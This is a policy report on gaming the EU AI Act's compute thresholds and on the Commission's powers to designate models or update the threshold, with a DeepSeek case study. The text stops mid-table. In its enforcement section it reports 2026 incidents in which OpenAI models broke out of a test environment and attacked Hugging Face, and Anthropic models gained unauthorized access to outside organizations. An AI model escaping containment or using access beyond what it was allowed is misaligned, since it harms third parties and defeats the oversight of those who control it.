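# Regulator designation powers and updatable thresholds as defenses against AI rule gaming

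## Numeric triggers and the ways to stay below them

Several laws on artificial intelligence reserve their strictest duties for models that took a very large amount of computation to train. A model's training compute is the total number of arithmetic steps used to train it, usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). A compute threshold is the number above which the extra duties begin. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose systemic risk unless its developer shows otherwise. The developer of such a model must evaluate it, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattack. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set reporting duties for models trained with more than 10^26 operations, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California, New York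 and South Korea also have laws with compute thresholds.

A model that took 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train falls outside the European presumption, however capable it is. This allows rule gaming, or arranging a model or its development so that it falls outside a rule while keeping the capabilities or risks that the rule targets. Regulators can defend against this by designating a model, which means deciding individually that it falls under the stricter duties regardless of its training compute, or by revising the threshold as technology changes.

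### Why lawmakers count computation

A regulator who wants safety work done before a dangerous model exists needs a trigger that applies before anyone can test the model. Training compute meets that need. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, point out that a leading developer commits tens of thousands of chips to a training run and so has good reason to calculate the total compute in advance. The AI Act relies on developers doing this. A developer must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that a model will cross it. In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the Commission asks for an estimate before the main training run starts.

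Compute also tracks cost, so a high threshold spares universities and small firms. At the rental prices that Heim and Koessler assumed, 10^25 operations cost about $7 million and 10^26 about $70 million. In principle, outsiders can check compute use, because a cloud company can see how much computing a customer used without seeing the model's design or its data. But according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the existing regimes all rely on figures that developers report themselves, with no independent technical means of verifying them.

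Compute is only an indirect proxy for risk. As Heim and Koessler describe it, more compute lowers a model's loss (its error in predicting data), lower loss tends to bring more capability, and more capability tends to bring more risk. None of these relationships is exact. Some abilities jump suddenly, a few got worse with scale before they got better, and the harm a capable model does depends heavily on who uses it and how well society can defend itself. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) treats capability as a better proxy than compute and risk itself as the ideal measure, but considers current risk estimates too unreliable to base decisions on. Both papers therefore recommend compute as a first filter, followed by closer examination. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that a threshold draws the line at a single point even though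 most risks vary continuously.

### Counting the operations

For most language models a short formula gives the total:

C = 6ND

Here C is training compute, N is the number of active parameters (the adjustable values the model uses to process a given piece of text), and D is the number of training tokens (the word fragments the model learns from). The 6 is the approximate number of operations per active parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more.

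Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Its training compute was therefore C = 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly four times the European threshold. Llama is a "dense" model, which uses every parameter for every token. Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token. For those models, N counts only the active parameters, which can be far fewer than the advertised total.

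The crude way to comply is to train on less data. By the same formula, a 405-billion-parameter model stays under 10^25 FLOP if it is trained on no more than 4.1 trillion tokens, about a quarter of what Llama was trained on, but it will be a worse model. Heim and Koessler call compute hard to circumvent because, with fixed methods, using less of it reduces capability. Rule gaming becomes attractive only where a developer can change the methods.

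The measurement also has a margin of error. The European Commission accepts any estimation method that is, in the developer's best judgment, accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. A developer who reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith may therefore have used as much as 1.04 × 10^25.

### Four routes below the threshold

In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) examined four techniques that cut training compute while preserving or raising capability. They took their estimates from earlier experiments, which they acknowledge were not designed to measure such savings. The figures are best read as a record of the loopholes as of January 2025, when the paper was written.

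Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model, usually on a small body of selected data. A developer could train a model to just under the threshold, then fine-tune it well past the line. If the law counted only the first run, the model would stay exempt. Pistillo and Villalobos wanted a test that would catch this but leave ordinary fine-tuning alone, which typically uses less than 1% of the original training compute. They took the smallest improvement that stands out from noise, a 2% fall in the model's loss, and calculated the extra compute needed to achieve it under the scaling law in DeepMind's 2022 *Chinchilla* paper. The total is 0.98^(-1/0.15), or about 1.144 times the original compute. They rounded the extra 14.4% up to 15% and used that as the point where fine-tuning becomes retraining. They acknowledge exceptions, including one method that drastically improved performance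 with 0.1% to 1% of the original compute.

The American order left it unclear whether fine-tuning counted. In Europe it does, and the European Commission treats everything a developer does to a model after the main training run as part of the same model. When a different company does the fine-tuning, the Commission's indicative test treats that company as the model's provider if it used more than a third of the original compute. Suppose one firm trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and a second firm adds 2.5 × 10^24. The total is above the threshold, and the addition is about double the 15% that Pistillo and Villalobos thought significant, but on a plain reading of the test the second firm does not become the provider.

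Reusing an existing model saves more compute. In distillation, a new and usually smaller "student" model learns from the outputs of a "teacher". Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that this and related techniques can reduce compute by up to about tenfold. One of their examples is Orca, a model with 13 billion parameters that learned from ChatGPT and GPT-4 and needed about a tenth of ChatGPT's compute. Tenfold seems to be the upper end for matching performance, because in other results in the same paper, distilled models equaled ordinary ones with 60% less compute, a factor of 2.5. A regulator should worry most about a developer that never releases a teacher above the threshold and sells only the student. Pistillo and Villalobos proposed covering every student whose teacher exceeded the threshold, or lowering the threshold tenfold for models built from existing ones.

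Six months later the European Commission took the opposite approach and excluded the compute used to train the teacher from the student's total. It does count the operations a teacher uses to generate training data that is not public, including samples the developer discards. This usually adds little. A teacher the size of Llama 3.1 405B performs roughly 810 billion operations for each token it generates, so a trillion tokens of training data would add about 8 × 10^23 FLOP to the student's total, about 2% of the compute used to train the teacher.

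Model expansion adds new parameters to a small trained model and then trains the enlarged version, which learns faster than a model trained from scratch. Pistillo and Villalobos list compute savings of 20% to 76%. The top figure is for an image model, and the language models in their list saved between about 22% and 60%. With a 50% saving, a model that would need 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP from scratch needs only 8 × 10^24. They suggested a European threshold of 5 × 10^24 for expanded models, or 2 × 10^24 to be cautious. The Commission counts the compute behind any reused weights toward the total, but expansion can still make that total lower than training from scratch would.

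The last route moves computation from training to inference, when the trained model is in use. A developer trains a smaller model and uses more computation on each request, for instance by generating many answers and keeping the best one. Pistillo and Villalobos estimated that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual computation per request could substitute for about a hundredfold increase in training compute, after which the gains level off. In mathematics and programming, 100,000 to a million times more computation per request could replace a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 in training. On these figures, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, which would normally use about 10^11 operations on a request, would perform like a 10^26 model if it used 10^14. (Their worked example gives 10^15 and describes the increase as three orders of magnitude, when it is actually four.) They suspected that few developers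 would do this, because it makes every request much more expensive.

That suspicion is harder to justify now, because heavy computation in use is how reasoning models normally work. They learn to write out a long series of intermediate steps before they answer. OpenAI had introduced the first prominent one, o1, a few months before Pistillo and Villalobos published, and they mention it in a footnote as a hint of what might come. A month later, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) argued that such systems let capability rise without larger runs of pretraining, the long first phase of training on general text. It also argued that the European cutoff might miss the real source of capability unless lawyers read its wording quite broadly. By September 2026 the complaint was standard. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares threshold regimes in the EU, the United States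 and the United Kingdom and finds that none of them addresses inference. Neither Caputo nor Ansari measures how much training compute reasoning has replaced, so no firm figure has superseded the old estimate of a hundredfold.

Reasoning models have also made the fine-tuning estimates less reliable, because developers use additional training after pretraining to teach models to reason. In 2024 Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pretraining compute. They observed that later training usually added only about 1% and that measuring every new version would burden everyone. They recommended this even though techniques applied after pretraining could improve a model as much as five to twenty times more training compute would. The small share was the stronger of their two reasons, and it is no longer a safe assumption. Europe's cumulative count now looks like the better choice because it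 includes any training that changes the model's parameters, though it still excludes the compute a deployed model uses to answer requests.

### Gaming and ordinary progress

None of these techniques is suspect in itself. Companies distill models because small ones are cheap to run, and they sell reasoning models because customers want better answers. Pistillo and Villalobos describe opportunities for evasion but do not accuse any particular developer of it. Heim and Koessler note that better algorithms lower the compute that a given capability requires, but they call this "natural progress rather than active circumvention attempts". The test would be whether the developer would have built the same model without the threshold, and outsiders can seldom tell.

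Older laws have failed in both ways. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, gives the example of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which banned placing nuclear weapons in orbit around the Earth. The Soviet Union developed missiles that traveled along an orbital path but came down before completing a circuit, which complied with the treaty's wording but defeated its purpose. The American Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 failed because Congress wrongly expected digital tape to become the standard way of copying music at home, and wrote a definition that left out computer hard drives. A federal appeals court later held that the Act did not cover an early MP3 player that copied songs from a computer.

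The choice of defense depends on why a dangerous model falls below the threshold, even though the reason makes no difference to the people exposed to the risk. A threat can deter a developer who is deliberately evading the threshold, but not one who has merely found a better method, because that developer isn't evading anything.

### A rule with a standard behind it

Legal theorists would call the 10^25 FLOP threshold a rule. In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the legal scholar Louis Kaplow distinguished rules from standards by timing. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, while a court or agency decides what a standard requires afterwards. The Institute for Law & AI article illustrates a rule with "Speed Limit 55" and a standard with "drive safely", examples it takes from the philosopher Frederick Schauer. Rules take more work to write and less to apply, so Kaplow favors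 them for situations that recur often.

That reasoning is hard to apply to frontier AI. Pistillo and Villalobos counted only about 20 models above 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2024, few enough for a regulator to judge one by one. But a developer about to spend millions on a training run wants to know beforehand which duties will apply, and it can know that only if the trigger is a number.

Designation supplements the numeric threshold with a standard. The European Commission can bring in a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. Designation can therefore take inference into account, but it requires examining models individually. Updating keeps the rule and changes the number. An update applies to every developer at once and leaves them certain whether they are covered, but the threshold still measures only training compute and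 misses computation spent in use. Lowering it far enough to catch small models that use a lot of computation when they run would also catch many harmless ones. Hundreds of models were already above 10^23 FLOP when Pistillo and Villalobos wrote.

### When the threat of designation deters

Whether designation discourages gaming depends on how likely and how quick it is. The following example is original to this report and uses invented numbers.

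Let C be the money a developer saves by escaping the stricter duties for the whole commercial life of a model (in this illustration C no longer stands for computation). Let R be the cost of staying below the threshold: extra engineering, dearer inference, perhaps some lost capability. The regulator designates the model with probability p, after a fraction t of its commercial life. Without designation the developer keeps all of C. With it, the developer keeps only the saving up to that date, tC. The expected saving is therefore (1 - p)C + ptC, and gaming pays if

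C[1 - p(1 - t)] > R

Suppose complying over a model's whole life costs C = 10 and gaming the threshold costs R = 3. If the regulator designates the model immediately (t = 0), gaming stops paying once the probability of designation, p, reaches 0.7. If designation takes a fifth of the model's life, p must reach 0.875, and if it takes three tenths, designation must be certain. At t = 0.5, gaming saves the developer 5 in compliance costs even if designation is certain, which exceeds the cost of 3. More generally, no probability of designation deters gaming once t exceeds R/C. With these costs, the regulator has less than four months to designate a model that sells for a year.

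With t = 0.5 and certain designation, any fine above 2 would make gaming a net loss again. Without a fine, the provider bears no burden for the period before designation. The European rules come close to this for a model designated on its capabilities, because the provider's extra duties begin only when the Commission informs it of the decision.

R, the developer's cost of staying below the threshold, matters as much as the speed of designation. As distillation and reasoning become normal practice, R falls, and the time a regulator has to act shrinks in proportion. At R = 1, the regulator has a tenth of the model's life. For a developer who would have built the same model anyway, R is zero, so the developer gains from staying below the threshold unless designation is certain and immediate. Designation can still bring that model under the stricter duties, but without having deterred anyone.

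## How the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold

Two chapters of the AI Act contain the rules for designation. Articles 51 and 52 define the systemic-risk category and the decision that places a model in it. Articles 90 to 92 cover the alerts, information requests and evaluations through which the Commission learns about a model. The AI Office, the Commission department that supervises general-purpose models, carries out most of these tasks.

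### Two conditions and a presumption

Under *Article 51*, as published online by the European Commission, a model belongs to the systemic-risk category if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models, or if the Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or an equivalent impact. The 10^25 FLOP presumption is part of the first condition, and it means the Commission doesn't have to measure those capabilities directly.

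A model below the threshold can therefore meet the capabilities condition without any decision from the Commission. If a developer trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and it performs as well as the best models in the world, the developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks, just as if the model had crossed the threshold. This still leaves room for gaming, because the developer is the first to judge whether its own model matches the frontier, and Article 51 refers only to "appropriate technical tools and methodologies" without setting a test score that would settle the question. A developer that doesn't want its model covered can conclude, perhaps in good faith, that the model falls a little short.

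Between September 2024 and June 2025, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre coordinated a pool of experts who produced six reports on how to tell when a model might pose systemic risk. Until a method for doing this becomes binding, the Commission and a developer can disagree about the same test results, and the Commission can end the disagreement by designating the model.

Designation can also rest on impact alone. A model of middling ability could qualify because a great many people and businesses rely on it.

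### From suspicion to decision

The Commission can open an inquiry on its own initiative. The scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts, can also prompt one by sending the AI Office a formal warning called a qualified alert. Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel needs reason to suspect either that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or that it meets the conditions of Article 51. The alert must give the facts and reasons and name a contact at the provider, and it may include information the panel gathered itself. At least a simple majority of the members, or 31 of the 60, must approve it, according to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025), which reproduces the regulation on the panel.

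An alert allows, but does not oblige, the Commission to use its investigative powers "for the purpose of assessing the matter", after informing a board of member-state representatives. This wording fills a gap in the law. Article 91 lets the AI Office demand information to check whether a provider is meeting its duties. Article 92 lets it evaluate a model when that information is insufficient, or investigate the systemic risks of a model already in the category. Neither article is well suited to checking whether a model belongs in the category. After an alert from the panel, the Commission can use both powers to find out. Without an alert, it could still frame the inquiry as a check on whether the provider broke its duty to notify.

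Article 52 mentions designation after an alert about a concrete risk, but not after an alert that a model meets the conditions of Article 51, which is the more natural ground. Article 51 refers to qualified alerts without distinguishing between the two kinds. Since the Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative, a provider's lawyers could probably use the omission to contest a designation, but not to avoid it.

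An information request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify what the provider has to supply, set a deadline and warn of fines. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* puts the maximum fine for ignoring a request or answering misleadingly at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can test the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can require access to the model, including its source code, through a programming interface or other technical means.

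The Commission then weighs the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act and decides whether to designate the model. If it does, it must add the model to a public list of models with systemic risk and keep that list up to date, while protecting trade secrets.

A provider whose model has been designated can ask for reassessment six months after the decision at the earliest. The request must give "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the decision. The Commission must consider the request but does not have to reassess the model. If it does reassess the model and upholds the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again. A provider that thinks the decision was wrong from the start has no new reasons to offer, so it has to challenge the decision in the EU courts.

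### Who has to prove the case

A provider whose model exceeds 10^25 FLOP can also argue that the model doesn't belong in the category, but its position is weaker because the model stays in unless the provider persuades the Commission. Under Article 52(2), the provider must show with "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that its model, exceptionally and because of its specific characteristics, presents no systemic risk. By contrast, a model below the threshold stays out until the Commission finds it equivalent to the leading models, with reasons that would survive a court challenge.

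Suppose the evidence about a model is evenly balanced, with tests that put it level with the frontier in programming and well behind in biology. The model is in the category if the developer used 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train it, but not if the developer used 9 × 10^24. Cutting training compute by less than a fifth therefore moves the burden of proof from the developer to a regulator that knows far less about the model. This is the main benefit of staying below the threshold, and the designation power doesn't remove it.

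### The Annex XIII criteria applied to DeepSeek

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released a model called V3 in December 2024 and a reasoning model built on it, R1, in January 2025. It published the weights (the trained parameters) of both. According to DeepSeek's technical report, V3 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token, and the company trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula for training compute gives

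C = 6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

This is about a third of the European threshold. Counting all 671 billion parameters would give about 6 × 10^25, six times the threshold.

The chip time that DeepSeek reported makes the lower figure plausible. Training V3 took about 2.8 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips, so the lower figure would mean that each chip averaged roughly 330 trillion operations per second, about a third of its rated speed at 16-bit precision. DeepSeek later reported that the additional training for R1 took about 147,000 chip-hours, or about 5% of V3's total. At V3's rate, this raises the total only to about 3.5 × 10^24 operations. Both models are well below the presumption threshold, so the Commission could designate them only by examining what they can do and how many people use them.

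Annex XIII lists seven criteria for that examination.

| Criterion | What V3 and R1 show | Effect on the case |
|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 671 billion in total, 37 billion active; the annex does not specify which to count | For designation on the total, weaker on the active count |
| Quality or size of the training data | 14.8 trillion tokens, close to the 15.6 trillion for Llama 3.1 405B | For |
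| Training compute, or cost, time or energy as a substitute | 3.3 to 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP; DeepSeek estimated about $5.6 million for V3's training, without earlier research | Against |
| Types of input and output | Text only, with no images, sound or biological sequences as separate modes | Mildly against |
| Benchmarks, adaptability, autonomy and access to tools | V3 roughly level with GPT-4o in DeepSeek's tests; R1 roughly level with OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and programming | For, and strongly for R1 in early 2025 |
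| Reach in the EU market, with high impact presumed at 10,000 registered business users | Businesses can download the weights and run them without registering | Uncertain |
| Number of registered end users | The count includes users of DeepSeek's own service but misses users of copies that others run | Uncertain |

The annex gives the criteria no weights, and Recital 111, in the Act's explanatory preamble, calls for an overall assessment, so one strong result could outweigh several weak ones. The case for designation would have been weak on V3 alone, but it became stronger with R1 in January 2025. DeepSeek reported that R1 scored 79.8% on a mathematics competition for American high school students, against 79.2% for o1, then OpenAI's leading reasoning model. These scores were self-reported, but anyone could download R1 and repeat the tests.

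The user criteria work poorly for open models. The 10,000-user presumption works for a company that sells access and keeps accounts. A bank that runs R1 on its own servers increases the model's impact on the European market but not its number of registered users. The Commission would have to estimate such a model's reach from downloads or surveys.

Because the comparison is with the most advanced models, the answer also changes over time. The chapter on general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, more than six months after R1's release. By then OpenAI and Google had released stronger reasoning models, which weakened the argument that R1 matched the frontier. By late 2026 that argument no longer held, although R1's capabilities had not changed since January 2025. There is no public sign that the Commission designated either model.

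### What the Commission has done with the power

The Commission has had the power to designate models since August 2025, but for the first year it had little means of compelling the evidence. The articles on alerts, information requests and evaluations began to apply only on 2 August 2026. Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable* (2026) reported that the rules for models became enforceable that day. The Commission had appointed the scientific panel two months earlier, according to its announcement, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026).

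As of late November 2026, official accounts report no designation of a model below the threshold and no qualified alert. The most recent, the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, covers the 23 November meeting and describes the first enforcement actions and discussions about the scope of the panel's initial work. The lack of any mention is good evidence that there has been no alert or designation, but not proof, because Article 90 does not require anyone to publish an alert.

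The public list should be the better check. Since August 2025, the law has required providers to notify the Commission of models above 10^25 FLOP, so the list should have entries even if the Commission has never designated a model. But the Commission's page on Article 52, which requires it to publish the list, links to its guidelines but not to a list, and its page on the panel doesn't link to one either. Most likely, the Commission has not published it. Until it does, outsiders such as rivals and researchers cannot tell which models providers have notified or point out which are missing.

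The Commission has used its power to request information. Mondaq dates the first formal requests to 29 August 2026 and describes two sets. One went to developers of some of the most advanced models and asked about security, independent external evaluation, and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. Chinese companies were among the recipients, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), but the Commission did not name them. (Arab48 describes the replies of the 30-odd companies as concerning safety; Mondaq's account is more detailed and assigns that subject to the other set.)

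Two incidents in the summer of 2026 led to further questions. During tests, OpenAI's models broke out of a closed environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and Anthropic's models gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the Commission was investigating both companies. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) gives a clearer sequence of events, based on an interview with Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology. The early requests covered general safety practice. On 6 November, the AI Office asked both companies specifically how many incidents had occurred and which ones affected Europe. The scientific panel contributed to those questions.

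In October, Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* noted that the Commission had established no breach and that the legal form of its letters to the two companies was not public. The inquiries concern how well leading developers control their models, not whether a model below the threshold belongs in the category, but they are evidence of how the AI Office works when it uses the same powers.

### The people who would do the work

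The panel is well suited to spotting a capable model below the threshold. The European Commission says the panel's tasks include alerting the AI Office to systemic risks and advising on how to classify and evaluate models. Members serve renewable two-year terms and publish declarations of interest. Most work in universities. The chair is Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, and the members include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI.

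Before the scientific panel was appointed, Kai Zenner, an adviser in the European Parliament, worried that national quotas would keep out people who had worked directly with the most advanced models. In Zenner (2025), *Europe’s Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*, he explained that member states had insisted on at least one expert per country and on reserving 80% of the seats, or 48, for experts from the EU and four associated countries. He wanted people who had tested models independently of the companies that build them. The panel does include some, such as Marius Hobbhahn and Adam Gleave, who co-founded organizations that do this work. But its members hold other jobs and it held only its second regular meeting in November, so it can raise an alarm more easily than it can run a long investigation.

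The AI Office's own staff carry out the long investigations. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) puts the evaluation unit at 36 people. Shortly before the powers took effect, Agence Europe reported that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. The two figures may overlap. These few dozen people have to review replies from the largest developers, follow up incidents, prepare evaluations and look for models that nobody has notified. A contested designation would leave them less time for problems at companies already in the category.

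### Models that nobody has notified

Article 52 lets the Commission designate a model as having systemic risk when it "becomes aware" that the provider has not notified it of the model. It can find out in several ways. Providers of general-purpose models on the EU market must normally keep technical documentation, including the number of parameters and the training compute, and give it to the AI Office on request. Companies that build products on someone else's model can complain to the AI Office that the model's provider is breaking the rules. Outside researchers publish test results, and the panel can gather information itself.

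Documentation is most useful against a developer that has miscounted its compute. It is much less useful against one that has counted correctly but stayed below the threshold through distillation or heavy computation when the model runs, because its records would contain an accurate figure of, say, 6 × 10^24 FLOP. Only testing the model's capabilities would reveal the problem, and the tests need to cover the model as customers use it, including the longest reasoning it allows. The AI Office can buy access to a commercial model like any other customer, but it needs the provider's cooperation or its powers under Article 92 to examine a version with fewer safeguards or a larger computation budget.

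Arab48 notes that the Act exempts some open-source models from documentation duties unless they pose systemic risk. A developer that releases its weights freely may therefore have no record of its training compute for the Commission to request. Whether it must keep one depends on whether the model poses systemic risk, which is what the Commission is trying to decide. However, anyone can test an open model. DeepSeek-V3 would have been an easy case because the company also chose to publish its parameter count, training tokens and chip-hours.

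The Commission's experience with incidents suggests that it misses a lot. Virkkunen told ECO that developers had reported incidents, but that the Commission lacked an overall view and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies do not always know what their agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) are doing. These were the world's best-known developers, and they had signed commitments and had a legal duty to report. A small company with an unusually efficient model would attract less attention.

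### How long a decision takes

Neither Article 52 nor Article 90 sets a deadline for a designation decision. The Commission has apparently never made such a decision, so its pace in other inquiries is the only guide to how long one would take. It sent the first information requests on 29 August 2026, and the AI Office was still analyzing the replies when ECO interviewed Virkkunen 72 days later. That inquiry covered many companies. An inquiry into a single model could go faster, but it would also require testing the model, weighing the criteria and giving the provider a chance to respond.

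In the worked example of a developer deciding whether to stay below the threshold, the regulator had three tenths of the model's commercial life to act, or 110 days for a model sold for one year. When avoiding the threshold cost less, the regulator had a tenth, or 36 days. About twice that time had passed by the interview. To deter a developer with such low avoidance costs, the Commission would have to begin testing on or before the day a model is released.

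The provider's liability also depends on which part of Article 52 the Commission uses. If the Commission designates a model as equivalent under Article 52(4), the extra duties begin only when it informs the provider. If it shows instead that the model had high-impact capabilities all along, the provider should have notified the Commission within two weeks and has been in breach ever since. On that reading, a fine could cover the months before the decision and restore the deterrent that delay removes. But the Commission would have to prove what the model could do at an earlier date, and to fine the provider it would also have to prove intent or negligence. A provider that had reasonably judged its model to be slightly behind the frontier would have a good defense.

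Providers of models placed on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have even longer to comply, until 2 August 2027. This group includes V3 and R1, so even if the Commission had designated them promptly, in the autumn of 2025, DeepSeek could have had almost two years to comply.

A designation decision applies to a named model and the later versions its developer trains from it. A successor trained from scratch is a new model, so if it also stays below 10^25 FLOP, the Commission has to start the designation process again. A developer that replaces its main model every year could therefore have an undesignated main model for much of the time.

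### Models kept inside a company or outside Europe

The Commission can designate a model below the compute threshold, but the Act's other limits still apply. The Act covers models placed on the EU market, and its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release. Under this definition, a company could run the world's most capable model in its own data center and the Commission could not designate it.

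The incidents of 2026 led to a dispute over whether the Act applies when a model escapes during testing. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity", as relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). He thought it a stretch to say that a company puts an agent into service when the agent escapes from a test. An unnamed Commission official answered that the Commission would not enforce the law in the testing phase, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

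Legal opinions differ. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026), Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch, who is a member of the scientific panel, argue that the Hugging Face incident was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. Hardwareluxx adds that the exemption for research and testing does not cover tests in real-world conditions, which gives the Commission another argument when a model acts on live systems.

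The official's position would still leave most internal models out of reach, because it applies only if a model escapes. If the model stays contained, the Commission cannot cite any harm and probably does not know the model exists. Internal use beyond research is harder to classify, for example if a developer spends a year using an unreleased model to write its commercial software. Recital 97 of the Act exempts models used for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. But it adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. The Commission could cite the word "always" to argue that such a model is covered, and the developer could reply that a recital cannot extend the definition in the Act's binding articles. The developer seems to have the better argument when the model is used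 only for research, and the Commission when the model does a company's everyday work.

The Act covers any provider that offers its model in the EU, even one based in California or Hangzhou. The Commission can fine the provider or, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU. A provider can avoid the Act by keeping its model off the EU market, but it then gives up European customers. If the developer has clearly excluded the EU market and another company still builds the model into a product for the EU, the Commission's guidelines treat that company as the model's provider. It then takes on the provider's duties, though it may know little about how the developer trained the model.

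The same limits protect a developer that keeps a very large teacher model to itself and sells only a distilled student. The Commission can designate the student if it performs like the leading models, and can ask about the teacher as part of the student's history. But it cannot impose the systemic-risk duties on the teacher while the teacher remains a research model that nobody outside the company uses, however much compute its training used.

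## How the European threshold can be changed by delegated act

The Commission can change the threshold by delegated act instead of designating models one at a time. A delegated act is a binding measure that amends or supplements parts of a law without new legislation. The European Parliament and the Council, where the member states' governments sit, can block a delegated act but cannot rewrite it.

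### What the Commission may change

The delegated power in Article 51(3) covers the thresholds for the systemic-risk category, along with the benchmarks and indicators that help show whether a model belongs in it. It refers to thresholds in the first two paragraphs of Article 51, although only the second contains a number, 10^25 FLOP. A lawyer could argue that this wording lets the European Commission redefine high-impact capabilities. That argument would probably fail, because the definition is in Article 3 of the Act, and Article 97 does not include Article 3 in its list of delegated powers.

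In its published answers on general-purpose models, the European Commission says that it could add thresholds as well as adjust the existing one. One candidate is a minimum score on a set of capability tests, which would make it harder for the developer of a model just below 10^25 FLOP to conclude that the model falls short of the frontier. A threshold for computation spent on each request would be harder to add, because the presumption applies only to computation used in training. The Commission could list heavy computation during use as an indicator of high-impact capabilities, but an indicator does not shift the burden of proof. Extending the presumption to cover such computation would probably require new legislation.

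Article 51(3) gives two examples of developments that could justify changing the threshold, and they support opposite changes. Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute, which is a reason to lower the threshold. More efficient hardware lets more companies afford very large training runs, which is a reason to raise it if the category is meant only for the leaders. The Commission favors the second reading, since in its answers it describes the purpose of an update as continuing "to single out the most advanced models". But the reference to algorithms would support the Commission if it wanted to lower the threshold in response to distillation.

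Under Article 52(4), the Commission can also specify and update the Annex XIII criteria for designating individual models. For instance, it could state whether to count a model's total or active parameters, or how to estimate the reach of a model that businesses download and run themselves. The lack of rules on these points would have made DeepSeek's models harder to assess.

Changing most of the rest of the Act requires an amendment by Parliament and the Council. This covers the definition of high-impact capabilities, the safety duties, the fines, the exclusion of research models, and the rule that a provider above the threshold has to disprove systemic risk. In its FAQ, the European Commission (2025) names the threshold among the parts it can update and says it reports to Parliament and the Council on whether the Act needs other changes.

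The law firm Pinsent Masons reads Article 51(3) as a statutory duty to update the thresholds when necessary, since the Commission "shall adopt" delegated acts. Courts can sometimes enforce such duties. In 2015 the EU's General Court ruled against the Commission, in a case brought by Sweden, for failing to adopt delegated acts on chemicals that disrupt hormones. But that law set a deadline, unlike Article 51(3). LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) notes that the Commission decides when to act if a law doesn't specify timing. Anyone suing over the threshold would have to prove that an update had become necessary, and the Commission could answer that it was still studying the matter.

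### The procedure

Before adopting a delegated act, the Commission must consult experts chosen by each member state. It normally also publishes the draft for four weeks of public comment. Once it adopts the act, it notifies Parliament and the Council at the same time, and they have three months to object. Either can extend this period by three months. The act can enter into force before the period ends if both tell the Commission that they will not object.

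Either Parliament or the Council can stop the act by objecting, but the voting rules make an objection difficult. Parliament needs the votes of a majority of all its members, currently 361 of 720, however many attend. The Council needs 20 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. France and Germany together have about a third of the EU's population, so they would need little help to block a Council objection to an increase in the threshold.

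In July 2022, the European Parliament voted on whether to reject one of the most controversial delegated acts the Commission has adopted, which classed some gas and nuclear projects as sustainable investments. Rejection required 353 votes, but only 278 members voted for it and 328 voted against, so the act took effect.

Parliament or the Council can also revoke the Commission's power at any time. Revocation leaves earlier acts in force, so if the Commission raised the threshold to 10^26 and then lost the power, the threshold would stay there until the legislature changed it. Otherwise the power runs for five years from 1 August 2024 and renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects at least three months before the end.

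### How long a change takes

The law limits only the length of the objection periods. The other figures below are estimates that assume the Commission has already done the technical work and chosen the new threshold.

| Step | Early clearance | Ordinary period | Extended period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting, consultation and translation | 3 months | 3 months | 3 months |
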